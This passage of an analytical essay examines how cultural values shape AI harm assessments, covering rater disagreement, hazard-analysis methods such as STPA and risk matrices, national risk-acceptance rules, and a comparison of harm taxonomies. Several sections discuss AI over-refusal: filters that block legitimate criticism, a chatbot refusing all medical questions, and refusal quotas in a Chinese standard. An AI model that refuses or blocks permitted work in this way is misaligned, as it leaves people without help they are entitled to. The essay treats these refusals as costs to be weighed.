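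Other features of the method make the estimate too low. An item that two quadrants condemn and two accept doesn't count as culturally sensitive, although it is at least as divisive as one that a single quadrant condemns. The comments in D3 and the posts in CREHate are all in English, and Davani and colleagues note that English data probably contains less offensive material about groups and politics specific to other regions. A dataset of Hindi posts about caste might divide Indian raters from American ones far more often, or divide Indians among themselves.

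### When one group's majority should decide

If a developer labels a flagged item as safe, Saakyan and colleagues count it as a false negative, meaning a harmful item the developer missed. This assumes that content is unsafe whenever a majority in one quadrant says so. Under that rule, quadrant III's votes alone would make about 60 per cent of the comments in D3 unsafe, before counting comments that only the other quadrants object to. Davani and colleagues chose many of these comments because they were contentious, so the share in ordinary text should be lower. But the rule always favours whichever group objects most, and a filter built on it would probably block a good deal of legitimate criticism, including criticism of the Catholic Church.

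Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the group that objects could lead to censorship and to models that refuse too many requests. One way to avoid this is to adjust a model to the place where people use it. That would spare secular users from rules meant to protect religious feeling elsewhere, but it could leave minorities worse off. A gay man in a country where most people approve of the comment about Uganda may feel more threatened by it than a gay man elsewhere, yet a local majority vote would label it safe.

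None of the researchers argues that developers should simply follow local opinion. Jiang and colleagues point out that some societies may accept death sentences for LGBTQ people, but that this does not make the practice right. Davani and colleagues warn that defining AI harms by a society's cultural values can be unfair to marginalised groups within it. They want developers to preserve disagreements between raters instead of replacing them with a majority vote.

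Even then, developers would have to decide which objections to act on, and they couldn't do that just by counting votes. An insult to a church and a threat against gay people can receive the same number of "unsafe" votes, but a developer could have good reason to allow the insult and block the threat.

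## Where values enter a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is an engineering procedure for listing what could go wrong with a system, ranking the dangers and choosing which ones to control. Engineers have long used such procedures for nuclear power stations and passenger planes, and some AI researchers now use them too. The procedure requires several value judgments, some of which look like technical choices. A developer who can't decide by counting votes which objections to act on therefore can't avoid value judgments by using a hazard analysis instead.

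The developer of a public chatbot that people in many countries use for everyday advice might worry about three hazards. The chatbot could give wrong medical advice, insult a religion, or reveal a user's private questions to relatives who share the account.

### Choosing the losses

One established method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas. It treats accidents as failures to control a whole system rather than the breakdown of one part. Analysts first choose the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could lead to a loss.

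In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. They counted as a loss any violation or disregard of something a stakeholder values, which is much broader than death or injury. *E-LENS* (2025) similarly gives fairness and reputation as examples of what stakeholders can lose. With a definition this broad, the list of losses depends on which stakeholders the analysts consider. For a Dutch tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, Rismani and colleagues listed the baby's life, the patient's privacy, lost time and the reputation of the doctor in charge, but not the distress of parents frightened by a false alarm.

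Their third system was a type of image generator that artists use for storyboards. After consulting developers and artists, they chose to analyze losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysis includes the spread of false or harmful content as a hazard but links it only to losses of quality and reputation. Under that list, a picture of the national flag as a bathroom rag would matter only if it lowered the quality of the work or damaged someone's reputation. The list would need another kind of loss to cover the view that the picture is wrong in itself.

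*Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines harm more narrowly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote it for people who draft safety standards. It limits harm to injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Wrong medical advice can cause harm by this definition. An insult to a religion or the disclosure of a secret causes harm only if it leads to damage to health, property or the environment. A team that followed Guide 51 might therefore drop those two of the chatbot's three hazards before scoring any of them.

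Evidence that users care about religious insults and that the chatbot produces them can't show whether the developer ought to count those insults as losses.

The same choice arises in public services. Avola is a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) includes an extract from the researchers' analysis of Avola, which lists three losses: denial of benefits, deteriorating performance and a citizen's inability to contest a decision. A finance official might have added payments to people who don't qualify. The researchers invited city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to contribute, but asked them to focus on mapping the system. That seems to have left the choice of losses, where outside views matter most, largely to the researchers.

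### Finding the hazards

The map shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For each instruction or decision, analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, or came at the wrong time or in the wrong circumstances. In one Avola scenario, a citizen's record is out of date and the program wrongly recommends refusal. The caseworker trusts the program because it seems to simply apply the law, so a citizen who qualifies gets nothing.

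Evidence can settle much of this step. The city could check how often records are out of date and how often caseworkers accept bad recommendations. But nobody had tracked Avola's error rate, and the city's assessment called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

Evidence can't fully settle where the map should end, because that is partly a choice about who is responsible. If the map ends at the caseworker, the obvious remedy is better training. But de Troya and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may be short of time and reluctant to disagree with Avola because they would have to justify each disagreement to quality inspectors. A map that includes those working conditions makes managers responsible too, so a disagreement over where to end the map is also a dispute about blame, as Mary Douglas would have recognised.

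The six people who annotated the map noticed different gaps. Civil society staff added ways to complain and asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments. City staff added the politicians who had commissioned the program. The ombudsmen's staff added least, and one said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. All six were looking at the same Dutch system, so their jobs probably explain these differences better than national culture does.

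### Scoring the chatbot

STPA's four steps do not include scores, so a team that wants to rank its hazards has to add them. A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Many teams score both from 1 to 5 and multiply them.

Suppose two teams assess the invented chatbot. They agree on how likely each hazard is, but not on how severe.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity, team A | Risk score, team A | Severity, team B | Risk score, team B |
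|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Religious insult | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Disclosure to relatives | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

The teams agree on every fact about the chatbot, but team A ranks medical advice first and religious insults last, while team B ranks religious insults first. If the developer must act on every score of 9 or more, both teams will control medical advice, but team A will also control disclosure and team B will also control insults.

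A severity score can also hide a factual disagreement. Team A may believe that some relatives will beat a young woman who has asked about contraception, while team B has never considered that risk. Evidence could then bring the teams closer. It would not help if both teams expected the same consequences but team B thought that a family has a right to know.

Multiplying the scores adds a problem of its own. The scores are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose team B explains that each step on its severity scale is ten times as bad as the one before. Severities of 5, 4 and 2 then become 10,000, 1,000 and 10, and multiplying by the same likelihood scores gives:

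- wrong medical advice: 2 × 10,000 = 20,000
- religious insult: 4 × 1,000 = 4,000
- disclosure to relatives: 3 × 10 = 30

Medical advice now ranks first, although team B has not changed any of its judgments. The likelihood scores are also ordinal, so spacing them differently could change the order again. Only team B's ranking of insults above disclosure holds under every spacing, because the team scored insults higher on both likelihood and severity. None of team A's comparisons holds under every spacing.

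The matrix's labels also reflect judgments. Van Veen's *Is it safe enough?* (2014) gives railway managers a simple example matrix whose top severity level covers severe injury, death, extensive environmental damage and any financial loss above €150,000. A manager who used it would treat a death and a €200,000 repair bill as equally severe. Van Veen acknowledges that organisations choose these values themselves, so the same risk can be red (unacceptable) in one organisation and yellow in another.

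### Tolerable risk and society's values

After scoring the hazards, a team must decide which risks to accept and which to reduce. Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". A product can therefore become unsafe without changing if society becomes less willing to accept its risks. It can also be safe in one country and unsafe in another.

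The definition leaves open which society's values apply to a chatbot with users in a hundred countries. The guide also lets drafters consider what is achievable, what the product is for and whether a measure is cost-effective, without specifying how much weight each deserves. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025, so this wording is still current. The French nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2025) similarly holds that the tolerability of radiation risk reflects the social values of the time, and that no universal level of individual risk separates the tolerable from the intolerable.

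Safety engineers already work with several national rules for drawing the line. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, describe three of them.

Britain's rule is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefit, and some are low enough to need no further action. For risks in between, an operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures are no longer reasonably practicable. British guidance that ASNR (2015) quotes sets the upper limit at about 1 death a year per 1,000 workers, and 1 per 10,000 members of the public exposed to a large hazardous plant.

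France's rule for transport, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because the rule compares overall safety, a new railway could be more dangerous for track workers if it were safer for enough passengers.

Germany's rule is MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality". It starts from the rate at which people die of technological causes, which include work, transport and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, at about 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year. A new transport system may add at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year, which is 5 per cent of that minimum.

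The rules can give different answers for the same system. The table applies them to two invented railways, with risks in deaths per 100,000 people a year. It uses the British limit of 10 for the public near hazardous plants.

| | Railway 1 | Railway 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the new system | 5 | 0.5 |
| Risk of the existing equivalent | 8 | 0.2 |
| GAMAB | Passes | Fails |
| MEM | Fails | Passes |
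| ALARP | Passes if further cuts are not reasonably practicable | Passes if further cuts are not reasonably practicable, or if the risk is low enough to need none |

Railway 1 is safer than its dangerous predecessor, while railway 2 is much safer than railway 1 but less safe than the one it replaces. Engineers can measure all four risks in the table, but not whether a society should care more about progress, a fixed limit on each person's risk or the cost of further improvement.

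None of the three rules transfers easily to the chatbot. GAMAB requires an existing equivalent, which could be a doctor, a web search or no help at all, depending on where the user lives. MEM counts deaths, so it gives no guidance on insults. ALARP could cover all three hazards, but only after someone had decided how much effort is reasonable to prevent an insult.

These rules are not a reliable guide to national character, because engineers evidently borrow rules from other countries when they find them useful. Koopman (2018) lists two other German principles, one of which resembles GAMAB in requiring at least the same level of safety. Norway's railway owner also applies something like GAMAB. A Swiss method described in Global Railway Review sets upper limits using MEM and then weighs further measures using ALARP. European Union law gives railways a common choice of following codes of practice,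 comparing a system with a similar one or estimating the risk explicitly.

Countries also differ over how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. A Dutch rule for hazardous industrial sites limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people:

maximum frequency = 10⁻³ ÷ N²

The Dutch limit on accident frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. The limit is once in 100,000 years for 10 or more deaths and once in 10 million years for 100 or more. A rule based only on the expected number of deaths would require the larger accident to be only ten times rarer, so the Dutch rule reflects an extra aversion to disasters. For accidents that kill 50 or more, the Dutch limit is once in 2.5 million years. Haugen and Rausand quote a British limit of once in 5,000 years for such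 accidents, which is 500 times more permissive, though British operators must still reduce risks below it where practicable.

### Choosing the controls

Guide 51 ranks the controls for risks above the tolerable level. Designers should first remove the hazard from the design, then add guards, and warn users only about the risks that remain. The chatbot's developer could design it without access to relatives' shared history, add a filter for religious insults, and tell users to check medical advice with a doctor.

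Every filter lets some harmful content through and blocks some harmless content. Suppose a loose filter stops 60 of every 100 insults and wrongly blocks 40 legitimate criticisms of religion, while a strict one stops 90 insults and wrongly blocks 300 criticisms. The strict filter stops 30 more insults but blocks 260 more criticisms, so it is the better choice only if an insult is more than about nine times as bad as a blocked criticism (260 ÷ 30 ≈ 8.7). Tests can measure how often each filter makes each kind of mistake, but they can't determine how bad one kind is relative to the other.

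Guide 51 also warns that a measure against one risk must not create another intolerable risk. A chatbot that refuses all medical questions will give no wrong advice. Refusing may do little harm to a user with a good clinic nearby, but a user with no doctor could lose the only advice available. The best control may therefore differ between places with different access to doctors, even if people there have the same values.

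When a control costs money, the developer also has to decide how much to spend on preventing a death. Norwegian transport planners use about 25 million kroner, while Norway's offshore industry uses 20 to 100 million and sometimes as much as 500 million. This variation within one country suggests that the industry can matter as much as the national culture. *Risk criteria*, guidance from the risk consultancy DNV, accepts that technical advice can guide such numbers but not determine them.

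### Deaths and money in frontier frameworks

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangers that would make them restrict or withhold their most capable models. These frameworks, and laws about the same models, often define the worst outcomes by the number of people killed or the financial damage. Setting such a threshold requires several of the judgments in a hazard analysis, namely which losses count, how much loss is too much, and how much financial damage is equivalent to a given number of deaths.

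A hypothetical threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident treats one death as equivalent to $10 million, which is within the $1 million to $15 million that Haugen and Rausand give as common for preventing a death. It also treats 100 deaths in one incident differently from 100 incidents with one death each. The Dutch rule for industrial sites reflects a similar choice, but it is written as a formula that anyone can dispute.

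A threshold of this kind arguably reflects particular priorities. It doesn't count desecration, humiliation or the breakdown of family obligations, so Shweder would place it in the ethics of autonomy. Measuring harm in money also gives less weight to poor people's losses. If an AI-enabled attack destroyed 10,000 homes worth $200,000 each, the damage would be $2 billion, which crosses the invented threshold. If the homes were worth $20,000 each, the damage would be $200 million, which doesn't, although as many families would be homeless.

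Defenders can reply that people agree most about deaths and large financial losses. People who care about sacred objects also care about staying alive, and regulators in different countries can count deaths more easily than they can compare humiliations. Frontier frameworks also have a narrow purpose, so a developer can leave religious insults out of its rules for withholding a model and still address them in its content policy.

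Jiang and colleagues' eight-country survey about online content supports only part of this reply, because people broadly agreed about financial harm but not about mass-scale harm such as terrorism. The survey covered posts rather than actual attacks, so it is weak evidence about how people view mass deaths themselves. The reply gives a good reason to include deaths and money in a threshold, but a much weaker reason to leave everything else out, and no reason to choose 100 deaths over 50 or 1,000.

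### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

If analysts' values affect their work, teams from different cultures should produce different analyses of the same system. A European project came close to testing this between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared analyses of the same ammonia storage plant by seven teams from Britain, Finland, France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. Each team used its own methods but received the same documents about the plant.

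All seven teams found the most important hazards, but their estimates varied widely. One team expected the arm that unloads ammonia from trucks to rupture or come loose about once in 270 years, while another expected this once in 6.7 million years. Estimates of how far a lethal concentration would spread from a burst pressurised tank ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. The six teams that calculated probabilities still largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. The seventh instead counted the safety barriers against each accident and reached a very different ranking.

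Lauridsen and colleagues name "national philosophies" as an important source of differences between risk analyses, but they did not measure culture, and most of the causes they traced were more ordinary. Teams assumed different lengths of pipe, took failure rates from different databases and disagreed about which causes of failure to include. They also understood terms such as "catastrophic event" differently, which would affect any scoring scheme. Five of the six countries had only one team, so a national difference can't be separated from a difference between organisations. Britain had two, but the published tables identify teams only by number, so readers can't tell whether the British teams were closer to each other than to the rest.

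Other studies have similar limits. *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods* compared nine partners' analyses of an imaginary hydrogen filling station. The partners had different "risk-assessment cultures", but these were professional traditions rather than the values of their societies. *Safety Risk Tolerance in the Construction Industry* found differences in risk tolerance among 11,997 construction workers in 17 countries, but these workers were exposed to hazards, not analysts deciding which hazards to control.

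The ammonia project also left out the step where culture might matter most, which is deciding what counts as a loss. The teams did not have to debate whether a cloud of poisonous gas over a town would be one. To test whether culture changes an analysis of a chatbot, researchers would need several teams from each country and have to let every team choose its own losses.

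## Which harms the main taxonomies include and leave out

Many teams borrow a harm taxonomy instead of writing their own, so one group's view of harm can shape products it has never seen. The main taxonomies agree about violence, child abuse and hatred of people for who they are. They differ over religious insult, family honour and the authority of the state. Culture affects what goes on a list, but so do laws, business interests and the practical limits of testing.

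### How a category becomes a test

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, publishes AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the benchmark's 12 hazards. Five can cause physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are "contextual", meaning they matter only for some products.

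Raters must apply each definition regardless of their own beliefs. Suppliers wrote 1,000 prompts per hazard for the official test and another 1,000 for practice. A group of language models, checked against human ratings, judges each chatbot's answers, and the chatbot receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

If a user asks for a poem mocking a medieval saint, a rater who follows the definitions should probably accept the poem, even if they find it vile. The hate definition covers answers that demean people for their personal characteristics, and the defamation definition covers false claims about living people. A chatbot that always writes such poems and one that always refuses could both be graded Excellent, so the developer would not learn from the benchmark that they differ.

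These categories also affect what AI systems refuse. Llama Guard 4, a filter made by Meta, sorts dangerous text into the MLCommons categories, and developers can use it to block prompts or answers. China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, listed 31 risks in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services and set numerical targets for refusals. A provider needs a set of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. These questions need to cover only the first 17 risks, which concern political and social order and discrimination. The model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covers subjects such as Chinese history, customs and beliefs. A national standard with the same purpose took effect in November 2025.

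A harm category can disappear when researchers relabel data from one taxonomy to fit another. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combined several datasets into an Arabic benchmark of 8,270 prompts and relabelled everything with the MLCommons categories. Prompts labelled "Politically Sensitive Topics" became defamation, and "Cultural Preservation and Social Issues" became "Others (non-harm)". The team dropped specialised advice because automated judges could not reliably check whether an answer carried a proper disclaimer. It also added 100 prompts about defamation because it had found too few to fill that MLCommons category.

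Abdelnasser and colleagues put harmful prompts that fitted none of their 11 named categories into a group called "Others", which their benchmark's main average leaves out. A model that gave unsafe answers to 5 per cent of the prompts in each named category, and to 60 per cent of those in "Others", would still average 5 per cent. The team reports "Others" separately, but readers who compare models by the average won't see it. Three of the five researchers work in Egypt or Saudi Arabia, and the team chose the MLCommons list for compatibility with other research. People may therefore use a foreign list without sharing the priorities of those who wrote it.

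Raters notice harms that their rating forms don't list. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to judge 1,000 AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and let them add comments. Fear was the most common emotion in the 5,372 comments, with 233 mentions. Nearly half of those mentions concerned violent images, but the next largest share concerned images marked as not harmful. A developer who kept only the labels would have lost that information. The comments cover the raters unevenly, though, because a third wrote none.

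A harm can have a category in a taxonomy and still go unmeasured if nobody has written prompts for it. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) checked the available data for six harm categories. It found material originally written in French for four categories, in Swahili for four and in Hausa for two. It found no Hausa material on self-harm, either original or translated. Hausa speakers presumably care about suicide as much as anyone, so this gap comes from a shortage of data rather than a difference in values.

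### Five lists and eight contested harms

Employees of Nvidia, Google, Meta, Intel and Qualcomm helped write AILuminate. Most of the academics who co-wrote it work in the United States or Europe, and a few work at institutions such as Makerere University in Uganda. The AI Verify Foundation, MLCommons' partner in Singapore, also helped develop it.

Peter Slattery and other researchers compiled the MIT AI Risk Repository from earlier lists. The first version, from 2024, sorted 777 risks from 43 documents into seven domains, ranging from discrimination to failures of AI systems themselves.

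The committee TC260 wrote two of the relevant Chinese documents. Its security requirements apply to services that generate content for the public. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is a broader survey of AI risks.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote its usage policy for its own customers. The comparison below uses the version of September 2025.

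The fifth list comes from *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer MLCommons benchmark with 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Local teams came up with the hazards themselves instead of adapting a Western set. Each prompt pairs a picture with a short text, such as "Should I gift this?" Raters judge whether the model's answer is safe, given local law and conditions, and separately whether it is appropriate by local custom.

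| | AILuminate | MIT repository | China's two documents | Anthropic's policy | Pluralis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written by** | Industry and academic consortium | University researchers, from earlier lists | State standards committee | The developer | MLCommons and local teams |
| **Religious insult** | Only if it demeans people for their religion | Only as toxic content | Discrimination by belief | Only hatred of or discrimination against believers | Inappropriate if it breaks a religious taboo |
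| **Damage to social harmony** | No category | Weaker social cohesion caused by misinformation | Harm to national unity and social stability | No category | Depends on local law and norms |
| **Threats to state authority** | Only violence, such as terrorism | Political manipulation, including by censorship | Subversion, secession, damage to the national image | Election interference; censorship for governments | Depends on local law |
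| **Family dishonour** | Only false claims about a living person | No category | Only an individual's reputation and honour | No category | Depends on local norms |
| **Sexual content** | Pornography and erotic chat, if relevant to the product | Part of toxic content | Obscenity and pornography | Sexually explicit content | Depends on local law and norms |
| **Hate speech** | Own category | Part of toxic content | Ethnic hatred and several kinds of discrimination | Own category | Own category |
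| **Harm to a community's heritage** | No category | Only loss of cultural variety | No category | No category | Only disrespect for local values |
| **Loss of control of AI** | No category | Own category | In the framework | Not in the usage policy | No category |

The taxonomies differ most sharply in the row on state authority. TC260 treats subversion and damage to the national image as risks in model output. Anthropic forbids customers from using its models to identify content for government censorship. A Chinese platform that used Claude to help enforce TC260's list by finding politically forbidden posts would violate Anthropic's policy.

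Family dishonour hardly appears in the main taxonomies. Ghosh and colleagues forbid false and damaging claims about living people and allow them about anyone who has been dead for at least 25 years. They don't settle how to treat the recently dead. A family that thinks a slander against a grandfather shames everyone who bears the name would have no rule to appeal to. A rater could object on the family's behalf only in Pluralis, and only if the insult broke a local norm.

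Taxonomies that list the same harm can also disagree about what makes it harmful. Four of the five lists explicitly mention pornography or sexually explicit content. In AILuminate, whether sexual content is a hazard depends on where it appears and who sees it. Its definitions allow a chatbot to encourage consensual sex, and a developer may decide that even erotic chat is not a hazard in a product for adults. TC260 treats pornography as an offence against the public, grouping it with subversion and ethnic hatred as content that violates "core socialist values".

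In their hate category, Ghosh and colleagues allow a chatbot to demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. This is a defensible way to protect political argument, but someone who had lived through a purge of "class enemies" might well have included political affiliation among the protected characteristics.

### Why the lists overlap

The wide overlap between taxonomies counts against the claim that each one encodes a separate culture. AIR 2024, an earlier comparison, arranged all the risks it found in eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and in 16 company policies, into a single scheme of 314 categories. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a single scheme can include items that only one government wants. The 12 entries under "disrupting social order" include subverting state power, undermining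 national unity and promoting "feudal superstitions", which are familiar from Chinese internet law. A developer who adopted the whole scheme as a neutral standard would also adopt these entries.

Lists of harms written for one country may be more similar to global lists than their headings make them look. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests language models in Bengali with 17 harm categories drawn from life in Bangladesh. They include acid attacks, dowry violence, child marriage, "eve teasing" (the sexual harassment of women in public), forged certificates, fake doctors and food adulterated with formalin. Few of these would be headings on an American list, but most would fit under AILuminate's headings. Acid attacks and dowry violence are violent crimes, eve teasing is sexual harassment, and forgery and adulteration are nonviolent crimes. Child marriage is the hardest to place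 because it could come under sexual exploitation or crimes against the person.

The local headings are still useful because a rater in California may not realise that a question about keeping fish fresh with formalin is about poisoning customers. The longer list reflects experience of danger more than a different morality, since Bangladeshis and Californians agree that poisoning customers is wrong, but only Bangladeshis have had reason to learn this method.

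The overlap also partly reflects how people choose which harms to list. The Bengali benchmark includes a harm only if Bangladeshi law forbids the act or if reasonable Bangladeshis of every political and religious outlook agree that it is harmful. It leaves out debates about blasphemy, criticism of the political opposition, sex work, questions about LGBTQ life, and controversial but legal religious practices. The legal test alone can't explain all these omissions, because Bangladesh's penal code punishes deliberate insults to religion. They also reflect a decision to avoid subjects that divide Bangladeshis.

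Ghosh and colleagues describe a "common-denominator approach" to different countries and expect some providers to be stricter. If everyone who compiles a list of harms first removes the disputed ones, the lists will be similar even if people's views differ. The similarity between AILuminate and a Bangladeshi list is therefore good evidence that Americans and Bangladeshis agree on a core set of harms, but it provides almost no evidence about how they regard blasphemy.

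*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian AI company Cohere, also tries to separate the shared core of harms from the rest. Speakers of eight languages wrote a dataset of harmful prompts and labelled each harm "global" if people everywhere would recognise it and "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. Training a model on the local harms also made it better at avoiding the global ones. The two kinds may have much in common, or the model may simply have become more cautious about everything. The labels depend on each writer's guess about what people elsewhere would recognise.

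### Law, taboo and danger

Local lists contain several kinds of harm, and only some of them are strongly cultural. Three prompts from Pluralis show the range. In one, a traveller asks about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal to bring into Singapore. In another, the user asks about giving a clock as a present, which can offend because "giving a clock" in Chinese sounds like a phrase for attending someone's funeral. In the third, the user asks whether to eat datura seeds. Datura is poisonous to everyone, but the prompt appears only in the Indian and Bangladeshi sets because the plant grows there.

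The first hazard would end as soon as the law changed. The second will last as long as people care about the omen. The third depends on where a plant grows, not on anyone's values. A list that marked all three simply as "local harms" would leave out these differences.

Parrish and colleagues separate safety from appropriateness. An answer that recommends a clock as a gift without mentioning its association with funerals is safe but inappropriate. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) suggests that the model should mention the association and leave the choice to the user. That seems better than refusing, which would not tell the user about the association. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for South-East Asian languages, instead makes "taboo" a category of harm. The category covers anything a country forbids "by law or culture", so it includes both banned objects and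 tactless gifts. The test also names caste among the grounds for hate, whereas AILuminate's definition leaves raters to infer caste from the phrase "sensitive personal characteristics".

The six teams' prompts shared less than 1 per cent of their text-and-picture pairs. This is weak evidence of how far their cultures differ, because the project asked each team for hazards specific to its own place. Agreement between raters within the same place is more informative. It was above 0.9 out of 1 in Singapore and Bangladesh, but between about 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan, so Indian raters often disagreed with each other about whether an answer was safe or appropriate in India.

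Only 12 people rated the Indian answers, four for each language. All the Hindi and Tamil raters were Hindu, even though religious offence was a more prominent reason for sensitivity in the Indian prompts than in any other set. Muslim Hindi speakers might have judged the answers differently. An Indian list of harms that replaced a Western one would still depend on which Indians were asked.

### Harm to a culture as its own category

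Most taxonomies list harms to people. In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) propose a category for harm to a culture itself, which occurs when someone misrepresents, marginalises or erases its beliefs, practices, language or identity. They argue that such harm erodes a community's sense of identity and heritage, and that a list of injuries to individuals will miss it. Shweder's ethics of community also allows a culture to be a victim, as does Schein and Gray's theory, in which people can see a nation as suffering harm.

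The examples do not support the new category very well. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate how it differs from general harm by contrasting a hostile question about gay couples who adopt with one asking how Bengalis exploit the poor. Any list with a hate category already covers the second question, because it demeans people for their ethnicity.

The way the team built the dataset made this more likely. A language model wrote questions on sensitive topics from sources such as the World Values Survey. GPT-4 then picked out the harmful ones, and the team kept only those that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer. To build a set meant to apply everywhere, the team put a phrase such as "Specifically in Bengali culture" in front of the same 863 questions for each of 11 cultures. Student judges later threw out more than a quarter of the 863 as misplaced, meaningless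 or not really about cultural harm. Because a toxicity filter looks for abusive language, it can miss cases where a model politely distorts a tradition.

*Going PLACES* (2026) has better examples. People in regions including Ghana and Punjab looked for failures in image generators. Asked for the Hindu goddess Saraswati, a model drew her with a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional stringed instrument, and often with the wrong number of hands. It replaced regional dishes with burgers and french fries. When someone in Ghana asked for a lawyer asleep in a "Boneshaker", a well-known local type of truck, the model drew a bed.

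No hate definition covers a generated picture of a goddess with a guitar. The mistake is presumably a performance failure caused by a lack of Indian images in the training data, not a clash of values, but whether it counts as a harm does depend on values. The picture may amuse a secular user and strike a worshipper as sacrilege. A school head may worry about a thousand such pictures in children's homework, which is closer to what Banerjee and colleagues mean by erasing a heritage. That damage comes from many pictures together, so a test that scores answers one at a time would have trouble finding it.

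### Omissions by design

Some gaps in AILuminate are mainly due to the test's format and purpose. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the test consists of one prompt and one answer, so it can cover only hazards that arise from the content of a single answer. This excludes loss of human control, which would result from an AI system's actions over time. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the consortium's president said that the benchmark is aimed at product safety. The omission of loss of control is therefore not evidence that the engineers who wrote the benchmark are unconcerned about it.

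China's documents support the same reading. TC260's security requirements for content services do not list loss of control. Its governance framework, from the same year, warns that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The same Chinese committee wrote both, so the difference must come from what each document is for.

Limits of scope can also be an excuse for leaving out a harm. MLCommons leaves bias out of AILuminate because, it says, testing for bias needs a longer context or repeated interactions. But IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, reports in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* that it was not difficult to draw out cultural bias with a single prompt in an exercise with 54 experts from nine Asia-Pacific countries. The bias also appeared in everyday use, without any attempt to trick the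 model. Single-prompt tests can therefore find at least some of this bias.

Ghosh and colleagues describe a separate effort to measure bias by comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in gender. So far it covers only stereotypes recorded in English-speaking American settings. Gender in America is a reasonable place to start if most of the volunteers know America best, but a team in Chennai might have started with caste. Here the choice of what to measure first seems to follow from who the volunteers were, and familiarity is enough to explain it without assuming that anyone thought caste unimportant.

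### State interest and popular values

A government's list of harms is weak evidence of what its people think. TC260's requirements protect state power, national unity and the national image, and the state that benefits from these protections also approves the list. Some Chinese people surely value social stability for its own sake, perhaps because they or their parents remember living without it. Others would like chatbots to engage with their criticism of officials. The list doesn't show how many people hold each view.

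Ratings by ordinary people would be better evidence. The low offensiveness ratings from Chinese participants in D3, the 21-country study of offensive comments, are hard to reconcile with the idea that strict content rules reflect an unusually sensitive public. But the sample was odd, and many of the comments were about gender, sexuality or religion, so the result has little bearing on attitudes to subversion. A direct test would have people in China rate political content in private, but researchers probably could not run one, and respondents would probably not feel free to answer.

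Laws can also differ from people's values in democracies and partly democratic countries. The Bengali benchmark ties its category of communal violence partly to Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018, which human rights groups condemned because the authorities used it against journalists and critics. When Bangladesh replaced the act in 2023, the category's legal basis changed, but popular feeling about mobs attacking religious minorities presumably did not.

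Law can shape what people report as harm. One participant in the *Going PLACES* exercise flagged a picture of someone chewing gum in Singapore, where the law restricts gum. Probably few Singaporeans think chewing gum is immoral. The participant may only have been warning, sensibly, that a tourist could get into legal trouble.

Western lists also reflect particular interests. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts on intellectual property, as many as on child sexual exploitation, and companies that own copyrights or fear lawsuits have an obvious reason to want the category included. AILuminate's definition of nonviolent crime includes "unlawfully" using regulated substances, although the benchmark treats all countries alike and their drug laws differ. A rater has to assume some country's law to apply the definition, and the English version of the test is written for the United States. Opinions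 of drugs also differ between countries, and marijuana sales were among the most divisive items in Jiang and colleagues' survey.

### Whether ways of life explain the lists

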